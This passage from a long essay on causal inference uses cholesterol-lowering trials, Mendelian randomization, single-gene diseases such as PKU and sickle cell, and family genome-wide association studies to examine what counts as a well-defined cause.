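Evacetrapib's result is harder to explain. The drug lowered LDL cholesterol by almost a third, which should have prevented a noticeable number of cardiovascular events even in a trial of about two years, but it prevented none. One plausible explanation is that CETP inhibitors such as evacetrapib remove cholesterol from LDL particles without removing as many of the particles themselves. Each particle carries one molecule of the protein apolipoprotein B, which evacetrapib lowered by only about 15 percent. If the number of particles is what harms arteries, "LDL cholesterol" is an ambiguous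 cause, because a drug can lower it by clearing particles from the blood, as statins mainly do, or by removing cholesterol from the particles, as evacetrapib partly did.

As with total cholesterol, when two routes to the same value gave different results, researchers looked for a finer variable to explain the difference. Pearl would expect this, since he thinks a vague state such as obesity needs a better description, not a list of interventions. Hernán can reply that comparing interventions showed researchers they needed a better description.

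### Inherited variants as a lottery

Drug trials last a few years, but genes can alter LDL for life. Mendelian randomization uses inherited variants as natural assignments of a cause such as LDL. A parent who has two different alleles at a place in the genome passes one to each child by chance, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a drug. People with the LDL-lowering allele should therefore resemble other people in diet, income and habits, which is seldom true of people with low LDL in general.

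*Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that a variant must meet. It must be associated with the exposure, here LDL; it must not be associated with unmeasured factors that affect both the exposure and the outcome; and it must affect the outcome only through the exposure. Only the first condition can be tested directly. An allele may be more common in an ethnic group that also eats differently, or it may affect the heart by another pathway, and no test can fully exclude either possibility.

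When the conditions hold, the effect per unit of exposure is the ratio

β = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]),

where Z is 1 for people who carry the variant and 0 for the rest, D is their LDL and Y is the outcome. The top line is the difference in disease between carriers and others, and the bottom line is the difference in LDL. The formula also needs a further assumption, for example that a unit of LDL has the same effect on everyone.

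In a 2006 study by the geneticist Jonathan Cohen and colleagues, about 3 percent of the white participants in an American cohort carried a variant that weakens PCSK9, the protein that evolocumab disables. Their LDL was 0.54 mmol/L lower than that of noncarriers. Over 15 years, 6.3 percent of carriers developed heart disease, compared with 11.8 percent of noncarriers. Dividing this 5.5-point difference by 0.54 gives a ratio of about 10 fewer cases per hundred people for each mmol/L reduction in LDL.

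Variants can also stand in for different drugs. In 2016 the cardiologist Brian Ference and colleagues compared variants in the gene for PCSK9 with variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block, in 112,772 people. For each 10 mg/dL reduction in LDL, the risk of cardiovascular events was 18.9 percent lower with the PCSK9 variants and 19.1 percent lower with the statin-target variants. These results match much more closely than those of the drug trials, which suggests that the two routes are versions of a single cause of lower cardiovascular risk.

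The method's results also match those of the trials for HDL. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises HDL and leaves LDL alone. Based on the association between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had 13 percent fewer heart attacks than other people, but they had about as many.

### Duration as a version of treatment

Genetic studies and drug trials give different estimates of how much lower LDL reduces the risk of heart disease. In 2012 Ference and colleagues pooled studies of nine variants in six genes and found that each unit of lower LDL went with a 54.5 percent lower risk. In the statin trials, the same reduction in LDL lowered risk by about 22 percent. It would take about three successive cuts of 22 percent to match the genetic figure.

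The difference in duration is the most likely explanation. Plaques grow over decades, so people whose LDL has been low since birth reach sixty with less plaque in their arteries than people who started a statin at fifty-five. Their risks differ, even though their blood tests at sixty may be identical. "An LDL of 2.5 mmol/L" therefore has versions that depend on how long a person has had it, just as the harm of a given number of pack-years depends on how the smoking was spread out.

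Recent LDL seems to affect risk more than its share of lifetime exposure would predict. A person with an LDL of 3.5 from birth to sixty accumulates 210 unit-years. A variant that lowers LDL by one unit removes 60 of them, and a statin that lowers it by the same amount for the last five years removes 5. If risk depended only on the lifetime total, the statin should have about a twelfth of the variant's effect, a reduction of roughly 6 percent. The actual reduction is 22 percent. This may be because lowering LDL stabilizes existing plaques as well as slowing new ones.

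The extension of the FOURIER trial comes closer to isolating the effect of past LDL levels. When the original trial ended, 6,635 participants entered a second phase in which everyone received evolocumab. LDL was then about equally low in people who had taken the drug from the start and people who had switched from placebo. Yet over the next five years or so, the first group, with a head start of only about two years, had 15 percent fewer cardiovascular events and 23 percent fewer cardiovascular deaths. The comparison is slightly weaker than a fresh randomization, because people who had died or dropped out could not join the second phase, but the difference is hard to explain if only current LDL matters.

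A Mendelian estimate therefore describes the effect of a lifetime of lower LDL. It has to be scaled down to predict the effect of taking a drug for five years, and we know the right factor for LDL only because we can compare the estimate with drug trials.

### When the genes and the drug disagree

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle like LDL with an extra protein attached. One gene largely determines how much of it a person has, and people who inherit high levels have more heart attacks. Human genetics had long supported Lp(a) as a cause of cardiovascular disease, according to Campbell's *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (2026). The HORIZON trial tested this with the drug pelacarsen in 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and an Lp(a) of at least 70 mg/dL. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug lowered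 Lp(a) by an average of 78 percent but did not benefit patients' hearts. In *Pelacarsen and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with High Lipoprotein(a)*, Cho, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) report that 12.3 percent of patients on pelacarsen had a cardiovascular event over a median of 4.7 years, compared with 12.1 percent on placebo.

Stephen Burgess and colleagues had already tried to allow for duration in 2018, when they used genetic data on both particles to estimate that Lp(a) would have to fall by about 100 mg/dL to prevent as much heart disease as lowering LDL by one unit. A 78 percent fall from 70 mg/dL is about 55 mg/dL, and most participants started higher. By that estimate, pelacarsen should have prevented at least 13 percent of events. The trial's margin of error runs from a 10 percent reduction to a 15 percent increase, so it just excludes the prediction.

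The result does not show which part of the reasoning failed. Lp(a) may cause damage early in life, in which case the conversion that works for LDL would not apply. The genetic variants may affect the heart by a route other than the level of Lp(a), which would violate the condition that nobody can test directly. Pelacarsen may also have a harmful side effect that cancels a real benefit. Other drugs that lower Lp(a) in different ways could help separate these explanations, but if they also fail, it will still be unclear whether a lifetime of low Lp(a) protects the heart.

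### From many routes to a route-free effect

LDL is in a better position, because most ways of changing it have similar results. If each drug's benefit came from a different side effect, it would be a strange coincidence for all of them to prevent events roughly in proportion to the fall in LDL. The inherited variants make the coincidence even stranger. This is good evidence for the kind of effect Pearl has in mind, that of changing LDL alone, even though no drug or gene does that.

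But the routes overlap. Statins and ezetimibe leave the liver short of cholesterol, so it makes more LDL receptors, and PCSK9 inhibitors stop the receptors from being destroyed. With all three, more receptors clear more LDL particles. If having more receptors benefits the heart in some way unrelated to LDL, all three would share that benefit, and comparing them could not reveal it. Evacetrapib, the drug in the tables that least fits the pattern, works by a different mechanism.

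The evidence is also limited to falls in LDL of up to about 1.5 mmol/L over a few years in middle-aged and older people, and smaller inherited differences over a lifetime. A researcher who follows Hernán can say that "lowering LDL by one unit for five years by clearing particles" is now defined well enough to predict heart attacks. A researcher who follows Pearl can use the same 22 percent as an estimate of the effect of setting LDL. Both would make the same prediction for a new drug that clears particles.

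One such drug is inclisiran, which stops the liver from making PCSK9 and needs only two injections a year after the first few months. American regulators approved it in 2021 because it lowers LDL, before anyone knew whether it prevented heart attacks. Steinzor (2026), in *Twice Yearly Inclisiran Cuts MACE Risk in First siRNA Outcomes Trial*, reports that it significantly reduced cardiovascular events in ORION-4, a trial of over 16,000 patients, but that its maker, Novartis, is withholding the size of the reduction until publication in 2027. Researchers will then be able to check the prediction if they know how far LDL fell in the trial. If the reduction in events is much smaller than predicted, they would have to decide, as they did with evacetrapib, whether the drug has a harmful side effect or LDL cholesterol is a flawed measure of the cause.

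## Single-gene diseases: genetic variants before and after gene editing

In a single-gene disease, the variant is itself the cause of interest, whereas studies of cholesterol use inherited variants to learn about LDL. One or two faulty copies of a gene are enough to make a person ill, or very likely to become ill. Since late 2023, doctors have been able to treat a few of these diseases by editing a patient's DNA.

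### BRCA1 before anyone could edit it

BRCA1 is a gene for a protein that helps cells repair damaged DNA. A woman who inherits one faulty copy still has a working copy in each cell, but if a breast cell loses that one too, it can pick up further mutations and become a tumor. In 2017 Karoline Kuchenbaecker and colleagues estimated that 72 percent of women with a faulty copy develop breast cancer by age 80. The figure for women in general is about 12 percent.

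Vandenbroucke and colleagues argue that BRCA1 is as much a cause now as cholesterol was before statins. They add that if Hernán and Taubman's objection to calling obesity a cause applies to states in general, then carrying a faulty BRCA1 gene cannot be a cause either, and epidemiologists would have to study only interventions, not the origins of disease.

Daniel and colleagues "strongly oppose" this conclusion. Obesity and a faulty gene are both states, but they differ in how much else has to change with them. There are countless ways to imagine an obese man as thin, but for the gene it is enough to imagine that one egg got the mother's other copy, with everything else unchanged. The change is also non-invasive, since a daughter who inherited the working copy would have had the same life if someone had arranged for her to inherit it. Noncarriers can therefore show what would have happened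 to carriers, as long as the two groups are exchangeable.

Pearce and Vandenbroucke add that fixed states such as carrying a genetic variant can be easier to study than actions. Sisters with different copies of a gene grow up in the same family, and few things could affect both which copy a girl inherits and whether she later gets cancer.

The reply seems right, and it shows a weakness in the comparison with cholesterol. A person can reach the same cholesterol level in many ways, but nearly everyone with a faulty copy of BRCA1 has had it since conception. The gene was therefore a better-defined cause than cholesterol even when doctors could change only cholesterol.

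### Phenylketonuria: one gene and two diets

Children with phenylketonuria (PKU) have two faulty copies of PAH, the gene for a liver enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, which is found in nearly all protein, including in breast milk. Without the enzyme, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the growing brain, and most untreated children develop severe intellectual disability. BioWorld's *In vivo base editing corrects two major phenylketonuria variants in mice* (2025) also lists seizures and behavioral problems. Children who start a low-phenylalanine diet in their first weeks mostly grow up with normal intelligence.

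Some of the evidence for the diet comes from an experiment that would be hard to justify today. In the early 1950s Horst Bickel and colleagues in Birmingham, England, tried the diet on a two-year-old girl who could not stand or walk and constantly banged her head. Over the following months she learned to crawl and stand. The doctors then put phenylalanine back into her food without telling her mother, and within days she lost most of what she had gained.

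With two genotypes and two diets there are four potential outcomes:

| | Ordinary diet | Low-phenylalanine diet from the first weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Two faulty copies of PAH | severe intellectual disability | normal or nearly normal intelligence |
| At least one working copy | no PKU | no PKU, but a pointless diet that may supply too little phenylalanine |

The effect of the genotype is the difference between the two rows. It is very large on an ordinary diet and small on the special one, so we can't state its size without specifying the child's diet. The effect of the diet likewise depends on the child's genes.

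Pearce and Vandenbroucke point out that PKU looks almost entirely genetic because nearly everyone eats plenty of phenylalanine and few people have the genotype, so genes account for virtually all the variation in who gets the disease. But if everyone in a town had the genotype and half of the children followed a low-phenylalanine diet, diet would account for virtually all the variation there, even though the biology of the disease would be the same.

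The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men lay bricks, we can count the bricks to see how much of the wall each one built, but dividing the wall between them makes no sense if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Genes and environment usually work together like the mortar mixer and the bricklayer, so the share of variation that comes from genes describes only one population in one range of environments. Lewontin thought geneticists should instead study how each genotype develops in each environment, which he called its norm of reaction. Each row of the table is a very short norm of reaction.

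The environment matters for BRCA1 too. In 2003 the geneticist Mary-Claire King and colleagues reported that 24 percent of BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers born before 1940 had breast cancer by age 50, compared with 67 percent of those born later. Some of this gap may reflect better detection, or which relatives the families remembered. But the mutations were the same in both generations, so if any of the gap is real, something else about women's lives changed the size of the effect.

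A gene's environment also includes other genes. One faulty copy of PAH has almost no effect on a child whose other copy works, but it causes PKU in a child whose other copy is also faulty. The effect of a faulty copy is therefore close to zero for most people and very large for a few.

The diet also has versions, which differ in when it starts and how far it lowers phenylalanine. In 1990 Isabel Smith and colleagues found that British children with PKU lost about four IQ points for every four weeks' delay in starting it. They also lost points if their phenylalanine stayed too low for months, since the body needs some to grow.

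### Casgevy leaves the sickle mutation in place

Sickle cell disease also usually requires two faulty copies of a gene, here the one for part of adult hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. A change in one DNA letter makes the hemoglobin molecules stick together after they release their oxygen. The cells become stiff and curved and block small blood vessels, which causes attacks of severe pain and damages organs.

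Babies with sickle cell disease are usually well for their first few months because their red cells still contain fetal hemoglobin, which does not include the faulty part. After birth, a protein called BCL11A largely shuts down its production. Some people with two copies of the sickle variant also inherit a variant that keeps fetal hemoglobin high, and they have few or no symptoms.

Casgevy, which British and American regulators approved in late 2023, imitates this effect. Doctors collect blood stem cells from the patient, and technicians use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that keeps the gene BCL11A active in developing red cells. Chemotherapy then clears the bone marrow to make room for the edited cells. In the main trial, 29 of the 30 patients with enough follow-up had no severe pain attack for at least a year.

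Casgevy changes a gene, but the edited cells still carry the sickle mutation, and patients can still pass it on to their children. The trial therefore measured the effect of changing the variant's surroundings, much as the PKU diet does, rather than the effect of removing the variant. The result combines the effect of raising fetal hemoglobin with the effects of chemotherapy, which can leave patients infertile.

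The effect of the sickle variant can also change direction. In places with malaria, children with one sickle copy and one normal copy are about 90 percent less likely to get severe malaria than children with two normal copies. Where there is no malaria, one sickle copy has no such benefit.

### Correcting the variant itself

In 2025 doctors treated an infant by correcting the faulty DNA letter that had made him ill. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with a severe lack of carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1), a liver enzyme the body needs to turn ammonia, a waste product of protein, into urea. Without enough CPS1, ammonia builds up and poisons the brain. *Building CRISPR-Based Gene-Editing Platforms for Personalized Medicine* estimates that the disease affects one person in 1.3 million. According to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, about half of babies with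 the early form die in infancy, even with a low-protein diet, drugs that remove nitrogen, dialysis and eventually a liver transplant.

KJ had inherited a different fault from each parent. To correct the one from his father, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and their team in Philadelphia built a base editor, a molecule that changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. *CRISPR Technology* reports that they designed and manufactured it within six months of his birth. Tiny fatty particles carried it through his blood to his liver. Correcting one fault was enough because a liver cell needs only one working copy of the gene. KJ's parents each have only one and are healthy.

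He received three infusions between February and April 2025. A year after the first, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) reported that he was walking and talking, could eat more protein, needed less medication and had better control of his ammonia levels during colds. Ahrens-Nicklas said the treatment "isn't a cure". *Rare Disease Day at NIH offers update on KJ Muldoon* (2026), from the patients' foundation NUCDF, describes his current condition as a much milder form of the disease.

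We cannot see how KJ would have done without the editing, and there is no comparison group. Still, children who make almost no CPS1 do not ordinarily come to tolerate more protein on less medication, so the editing very probably helped. The treatment is well described, but how much of his liver it changed has not been measured. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, it would not be ethically acceptable to take a liver sample from a small child who is doing well.

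Other diseases may follow. Palmgren (2026), in *Beam Advances Base Editing For PKU*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a trial of a base editor for PKU, starting with a common PAH variant. Tundra Space's *Study of LNP.UCD.ABE in Patients With Urea Cycle Disorders* lists a trial that is recruiting five children with severe diseases of the ammonia pathway. Children with faults in any of seven genes, including CPS1, are eligible, so they may receive editors aimed at different faults. A new FDA framework would treat all such versions of an editor as one drug, and the hospital says that good results in as few as five to ten patients might be enough for approval. Pooling the children relies on a consistency assumption. Which letter the editor corrects will probably matter little, but the seven diseases differ in severity, and some also cause harmful substances other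 than ammonia to build up.

### Ways of being without a variant

KJ could have been "without the variant" in several senses, and they lead to different outcomes:

| Change | Where the father's variant remains | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inheriting his father's working copy instead | nowhere | a healthy carrier of his mother's variant |
| Base editing from about seven months | some liver cells and the rest of the body | milder disease, plus any harm from the first months |
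| Liver transplant | everywhere except the liver | ammonia under control, but lifelong drugs against rejection |
| Diet and medication | every cell | about a 50 percent risk of dying in infancy, and continuing danger afterwards |

In the last row he still has the variant, and doctors treat its consequences. The transplant row shows that gene editing was less of a turning point than it seems. Surgeons could replace a liver full of faulty cells decades ago, and in 1984 doctors reported that a bone marrow transplant given to a girl for leukemia had also cured her sickle cell disease. Even if causes had to be changeable, the sickle variant would have qualified as a cause long before Casgevy, at least in the blood.

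If only editing counted as an intervention, the requirement would have the same odd result here as it did for fluid pressure deep underground. KJ's variant would have become a cause in 2025, while a faulty BRCA1 copy in breast tissue would still not be one, simply because the fatty particles that carry the editor end up in the liver.

The timing of a change matters because some damage is permanent. If doctors corrected PAH in an adult with PKU who had never followed the diet, she could probably eat normally, but she would not recover the abilities she lost as a child. For an adult who had followed the diet from birth, the same edit would mainly make meals easier. But the earliest edit is not always the best. Xinhua's *Gene editing approach could provide lasting treatment for rare liver disease* (2026) explains that conventional gene therapy, which adds an extra copy of a gene, can fade in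 young children because new, untreated cells dilute the treated ones.

A newborn's liver grows about tenfold by adulthood. By a rough calculation, if doctors add a working copy of the gene to 40 percent of the cells, and the added copies are not duplicated when cells divide, only about 4 percent of the adult's liver cells will have one. If they repair the gene instead, the repair is copied with the rest of the DNA, so the share would stay near 40 percent. In a related report on diseases of the ammonia pathway, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia says that researchers typically expect to need about 10 percent correction for patients to benefit. The two treatments could therefore look equally successful in a baby but have quite different results twenty years later. The Australian team that Xinhua describes repairs the gene in its natural place for this reason, but has so far tested the method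 only in the laboratory.

The 10 percent figure depends on how the disease works. Ammonia travels in the blood, so a minority of healthy liver cells can clear it for the whole body. Corrected breast cells cannot protect the others, because a single uncorrected cell can start a tumor. If each faulty cell adds equally to the risk, correcting 40 percent of a carrier's breast cells would remove about 40 percent of her extra risk, and correcting 10 percent would remove about 10 percent. Losing the variant in some cells could therefore bring near-normal health in one disease and a modest benefit in another.

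When geneticists speak of "the effect of the variant", they usually mean the first row of the table, which compares a person who has had the variant since conception with the same person without it since conception, in the environment of the population they studied. Their data support this reading because almost everyone who lacks a disease variant has lacked it since conception, so VanderWeele and Hernán's formula assigns nearly all the weight to that version. The 60-point difference in breast cancer risk between BRCA1 carriers and other women is one such effect.

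Nobody has produced that change in a person. Couples can use in vitro fertilization to choose an embryo without a variant, but they then have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. Editing a fertilized egg would come closer. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to copy a natural variant that protects against HIV. The edits did not match the natural variant, and at least one twin seems to have a mixture of edited and unedited cells, so even this early edit was not the clean swap that Daniel and colleagues imagine.

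Hernán's advice to name the intervention is useful here, although the effect of the variant was well defined without it. Pearce and Vandenbroucke note that screening, breast removal and ovary removal each change a carrier's risk by a different amount, none of them equal to the difference between carriers and noncarriers. A woman can use the 60-point difference to see how much of her risk comes from her faulty copy, but to decide on an operation she needs results from carriers who had it.

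## Common genetic variants: what the effect of an allele means

A faulty copy of BRCA1 raises a woman's risk of breast cancer by tens of percentage points, but most variants that influence height, blood pressure or school results have tiny effects. One allele might make a person a millimeter taller, and thousands of such variants act together. Geneticists usually call a variant common when its rarer allele makes up more than about 1 percent of the copies in a population. Nobody edits people's DNA to change traits like height, so what researchers know about these effects comes almost entirely from comparing people who inherited different alleles.

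### From association to inheritance

In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers read people's DNA at hundreds of thousands or millions of places where the letter commonly varies. If the alleles at one place are A1 and A2, each person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of A2. At each place, the researchers fit a straight line to a trait, such as height, against the number of copies, and the slope is the average difference in the trait per copy. With so many tests, some will show strong associations by chance, so researchers usually count an association only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 times in 100 million.

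The slope mixes the effect of a person's own alleles with several other things, which Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) try to separate in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*. If A2 happens to be more common in a region where people eat better, it will seem to make people taller even if it does nothing. A child with A2 inherited it from a parent, and if A2 helped that parent stay in school longer, the child may have grown up with more books. Tall people also tend to have children with tall people, so alleles for tallness on different chromosomes end up in the same families, and the slope for each one includes some of the effects of the others.

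Family studies can remove most of this by using the random inheritance that Mendelian randomization also relies on. A parent who has one A1 and one A2 is equally likely to pass on either. The statistician R. A. Fisher said in a 1951 lecture that the genotypes possible from one mating "have been beautifully randomized by the meiotic process", meaning the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Tang, Cabreros and Storey (2026), who quote the lecture in *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population-Sampled Parent–Child Trios*, point out that this randomization happens before anything else that could influence the child's trait.

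To use the random inheritance of alleles, researchers need DNA from both parents or from several siblings. A child's number of copies of an allele is the average of the parents' numbers plus a random deviation. If both parents have one copy, for example, the child should have one on average, so a child with two has a deviation of +1. By including the parents' genotypes in the regression, researchers compare children only on these deviations, which are unrelated to diet, books or region. An allele that a parent has but did not pass on makes a good control, since it comes with the same family and ancestry but never enters the child's cells. Because researchers want the effect of the allele itself, they don't need Mendelian randomization's assumption that it acts through only one pathway.

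### What happens to the associations within families

Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, applied this method to a Norwegian study with DNA from 44,017 complete trios of mother, father and child. They compared ordinary associations with associations that adjust for the parents' genotypes.

| | Height at age 7 | School tests at age 10 |
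|---|---|---|
| Trios in the analysis | 23,786 | 41,761 |
| Variants past the usual threshold, ignoring parents | 98 | 26 |
| Variants past the threshold, allowing for parents | 5 | 1 |
| Average shrinkage of previously reported associations | 11% | 23% |
| Variation that common variants account for, ignoring parents | 35% | 31% |
| Variation that common variants account for, allowing for parents | 22% | 22% |

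Most of the drop from 98 variants to 5 comes from a loss of precision. The family analysis discards all the differences between families, which made its margins of error about 38 percent wider. If an estimate also shrinks by 11 percent, it becomes about 35 percent smaller relative to its margin of error, so a variant needs an original signal about one and a half times the threshold to still pass. The shrinkage is a better guide than the number of variants that pass. It suggests that most of the known associations with height reflect the child's own DNA, and that nearly a quarter of the average association with school results comes from other sources.

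An earlier study of 178,086 siblings, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022), also found smaller estimates within families for height, education, cognitive ability and smoking. The estimates for LDL cholesterol hardly changed, which is reassuring for the genetic evidence about LDL and heart disease. Tan and colleagues combined data from 17 cohorts and found that within-family and standard estimates were not perfectly correlated across the genome for 27 of 30 traits, with a correlation of about 0.69 for educational attainment. They think differences in ancestry are the main reason, even though researchers routinely try to adjust for them.

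### Fisher's average effect

Even a study free of all these distortions reports one number for an allele whose effect, as in the single-gene diseases, may depend on the other allele at the same place (dominance), on alleles elsewhere in the genome (epistasis) or on the environment. *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits* notes that there are roughly 10 million common single-letter variants. Since a person can have 0, 1 or 2 copies of each, there are 3 to the power of 10 million possible combinations, and nobody could measure an allele's effect in every one. Geneticists therefore have to take an average and decide how to weight it.

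Fisher proposed the average effect in 1930. Lee and Chow (2013) argue in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* that he meant it as a causal quantity, distinct from an association he called the average excess. In 1941 he described the average effect as what would happen if "the gene substitution is experimentally brought about, as it might be by mutation". He was already thinking in terms of alternatives in 1919, when he wrote that calling a boy tall because he was well fed implies that the boy might have been worse fed and would then have been shorter.

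In Lee and Chow's example of 100 individuals, changing A1A1 to A1A2 adds 3 units to a trait, and changing A1A2 to A2A2 subtracts 2.

| Genotype | Number of individuals | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| A1A1 | 40 | 0 |
| A1A2 | 40 | 3 |
| A2A2 | 20 | 1 |

To find the average excess, we put the 40 A1A1 individuals and half of the A1A2 individuals in one group and everyone else in another. The groups average 1 and 2, so the average excess is 1. The average excess only describes the population as it is.

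We could find a causal effect by picking an A1 allele at random in a newly fertilized egg and changing it to A2. Of the 120 A1 alleles, 80 sit beside another A1 and 40 beside an A2, so the average change is (80 × 3 − 40 × 2)/120, or about 1.33. The geneticist Douglas Falconer thought this was what Fisher meant, and in 1985 he was surprised to find that it did not match Fisher's own formula, the slope of the regression line. That slope is 6/7 here, or about 0.86.

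Lee and Chow resolve the conflict with a condition that Falconer overlooked. Fisher wanted the substitutions to leave the population's mating pattern unchanged, because he regarded how alleles pair up as part of the environment. If P, 2Q and R are the shares of A1A1, A1A2 and A2A2, the ratio Q²/(PR) must not change. This ratio is 1 when people mate at random, and 0.2²/(0.4 × 0.2) = 0.5 in this population. To keep it at 0.5, we have to change four A1A1 individuals for every three A1A2 individuals, whereas Falconer's random choice changes two for every one. The average is then (4 × 3 − 3 × 2)/7 = 6/7, which matches the slope.

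Fisher's weighting suits his purpose of working out how natural selection changes a population, but it is not the obvious choice for finding out what a mutation does. If every copy of A2 added the same amount, Falconer's average and Fisher's would be equal, and the choice between them would not matter.

Environments raise a similar problem, which Lee and Chow handle with Pearl's do-operation. They change a person's allele but leave her in her current environment, so the overall mix of environments stays constant. If we instead kept each genotype in the environments where it now occurs, a person whose A1 became A2 might also have to move, and the calculation could show an effect of the allele when it has none in any environment. That would violate Woodward's condition that an intervention must not reach the outcome by another route. Lee and Chow also warn against counting too much as environment.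 If a variant lets people digest milk, and they drink more of it and grow taller, the milk is part of the variant's effect.

### One allele and five averages

Veller, Przeworski and Coop (2024), in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects*, define the effect of an allele by several imagined changes. One reassigns genotypes at random, regardless of where people live. Another changes A1 to A2 in an egg or sperm, and a third changes A2 to A1. These definitions give the same effect if the allele does the same thing in every environment, but not if its effect depends on an environment that is more common among carriers of one allele.

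Suppose, with invented numbers, that a northern and a southern population are equally large and people mate at random within each. A2 makes up 50 percent of the alleles in the north and 10 percent in the south. Each copy adds 2 cm to a person's height in the north and nothing in the south, perhaps because of diet. People without A2 are equally tall in both places.

| Imagined change or study | Weight on the north | Effect per copy (cm) |
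|---|---|---|
| Randomize genotypes | 50% | 1.00 |
| Flip A1 to A2 | 36% | 0.71 |
| Flip A2 to A1 | 83% | 1.67 (a loss) |
| Family study | 74% | 1.47 |
| Regression on everyone together | 90% | 1.80 |

Randomizing gives an effect of 1, the simple average of 2 in the north and 0 in the south. A random A1 allele probably comes from the south, which has 90 A1 alleles for every 50 in the north, so the average effect of flipping one is 2 × 50/140 ≈ 0.71. A random A2 allele probably comes from the north, which has 50 A2 alleles for every 10 in the south, so the average effect of flipping one is 2 × 50/60 ≈ 1.67. Weighting these two effects by how common each allele is overall gives the randomized effect: 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 1.67 ≈ 1.

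Only parents with one copy of each allele contribute to a family study's estimate. Half of the parents in the north and 18 percent in the south have one of each, so the estimate is 2 × 50/68, or about 1.47. The ordinary regression uses differences between north and south as well as within them. Its slope is the covariance between height and number of copies, 0.9, divided by the variance of the number of copies, 0.5, which is 1.8.

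The regression also depends on people without A2 being equally tall in both places. If southerners were 4.5 cm taller for unrelated reasons, the slope would fall to zero, but the family estimate would remain 1.47. A perfect adjustment for region would also give 1.47.

The randomized effect and the two flips are all correct answers to different questions. For example, if A2 were harmful and doctors could edit it out of the people who have it, the benefit per allele would be 1.67. Epidemiologists draw the same distinction when they separate a drug's effect in the people who take it from its effect in the people who don't. Unlike obesity, A2 has no hidden versions of treatment, because it is the same letter in the north and the south. The numbers differ because they are averages over different people, and specifying the change more precisely won't make them agree unless we also say whose alleles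 change.

The example exaggerates the problem to make it visible. If the effects were 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 2 and 0, the family estimate would be 1.05 and the randomized effect 1. Veller and colleagues expect the bias in family studies to be smaller than the bias from confounding in ordinary studies. There is limited evidence that common variants act differently in different human environments, although such differences are widespread in plants and animals, where researchers can control both genotype and environment.

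### Children the lottery leaves out

When both parents have two copies of A1, each still passes on one copy at random, but every child is A1A1 unless a new mutation occurs. Positivity therefore fails, because no children with the same parental genotypes inherit A2 and can serve as a comparison. A parent with two copies of A2 contributes no information either, since all of that parent's children inherit A2 from them.

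In Veller and colleagues' notation, the family estimate is therefore

α + E[α_f | a parent is heterozygous],

where α is the average effect in the whole population, α_f is how far the effect in family f departs from that average, and a heterozygous parent has one copy of each allele. In the example α is 1, and α_f is +1 in the north and −1 in the south. Since 74 percent of the heterozygous parents live in the north, the second term is about 0.47.

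The estimate is still a causal effect for the children of heterozygous parents. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, a term they use for trials in which some people ignore their assignment and the result describes only those who comply. But few people would choose this group as the one they wanted to know about, and the share of parents who are heterozygous depends on how common the allele is. With random mating, half of parents are heterozygous if the allele frequency is 50 percent, but only about 2 percent are if it is 1 percent.

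Recruitment can bias even this result. Veller and colleagues note that the random inheritance of alleles no longer protects a study if families enter it because of a heritable trait. If families join only when the child is healthy, for example, the children in the study are no longer a representative sample of the genotypes their parents could have passed on.

### A marker near the cause

Most variants that a GWAS associates with a trait probably have no effect on it. Alleles that lie close together on a chromosome tend to stay together over many generations, so a variant that does nothing can be associated with height because a nearby variant affects height. Changing only the first variant, called a marker, would not change height, just as moving the barometer's needle would not change the weather.

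Researchers can still define an effect for the marker by imagining that they swap a stretch of DNA around it. Suppose that the causal allele A adds 1 cm to height, and that A occurs on 90 percent of the chromosomes that have the marker allele M and on 20 percent of those that have the alternative, m. If we replace the stretch around an m with the same stretch from a random chromosome that has M, the result depends on its length:

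- If the stretch does not reach the causal site, the effect is zero.
- If it does, the average effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 cm.

The size of "the effect of M" is therefore undefined until we specify how much DNA comes with M. This is the problem of multiple versions of a treatment, so Hernán's advice to describe the intervention applies directly.

The estimate from a family study depends only on the chromosomes of heterozygous parents. If A occurs on 80 percent of their M chromosomes and 30 percent of their m chromosomes, the estimate is 0.5 cm, even though A has the same effect in everyone. If the two sites separate 1 percent of the time when a parent makes an egg or sperm, the estimate falls by 2 percent.

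Children inherit chromosomes in long stretches, so the randomization applies to a whole stretch rather than to a single variant. The estimated effect of one variant therefore includes the effects of any causal neighbors that tend to be inherited with it. Tan and colleagues count those neighbors' effects as part of what they call a direct genetic effect. Tang and colleagues call a variant "directly causal" only if it affects the trait itself. If its association comes from a neighbor, they say it is in "causal linkage" with the trait. Family data can show that something on the stretch matters, but identifying the causal variant usually takes other evidence, such as laboratory experiments that change only that variant.

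### Trio tests with potential outcomes

Tang and colleagues also define the effect of an inherited allele in terms of potential outcomes. For a heterozygous parent with alleles A1 and A2, Y(1) is the trait the child would have if that parent had passed on A2, and Y(0) is the trait if the parent had passed on A1. Their transmission mean test estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over children of heterozygous parents, giving equal weight to the mother's side and the father's.

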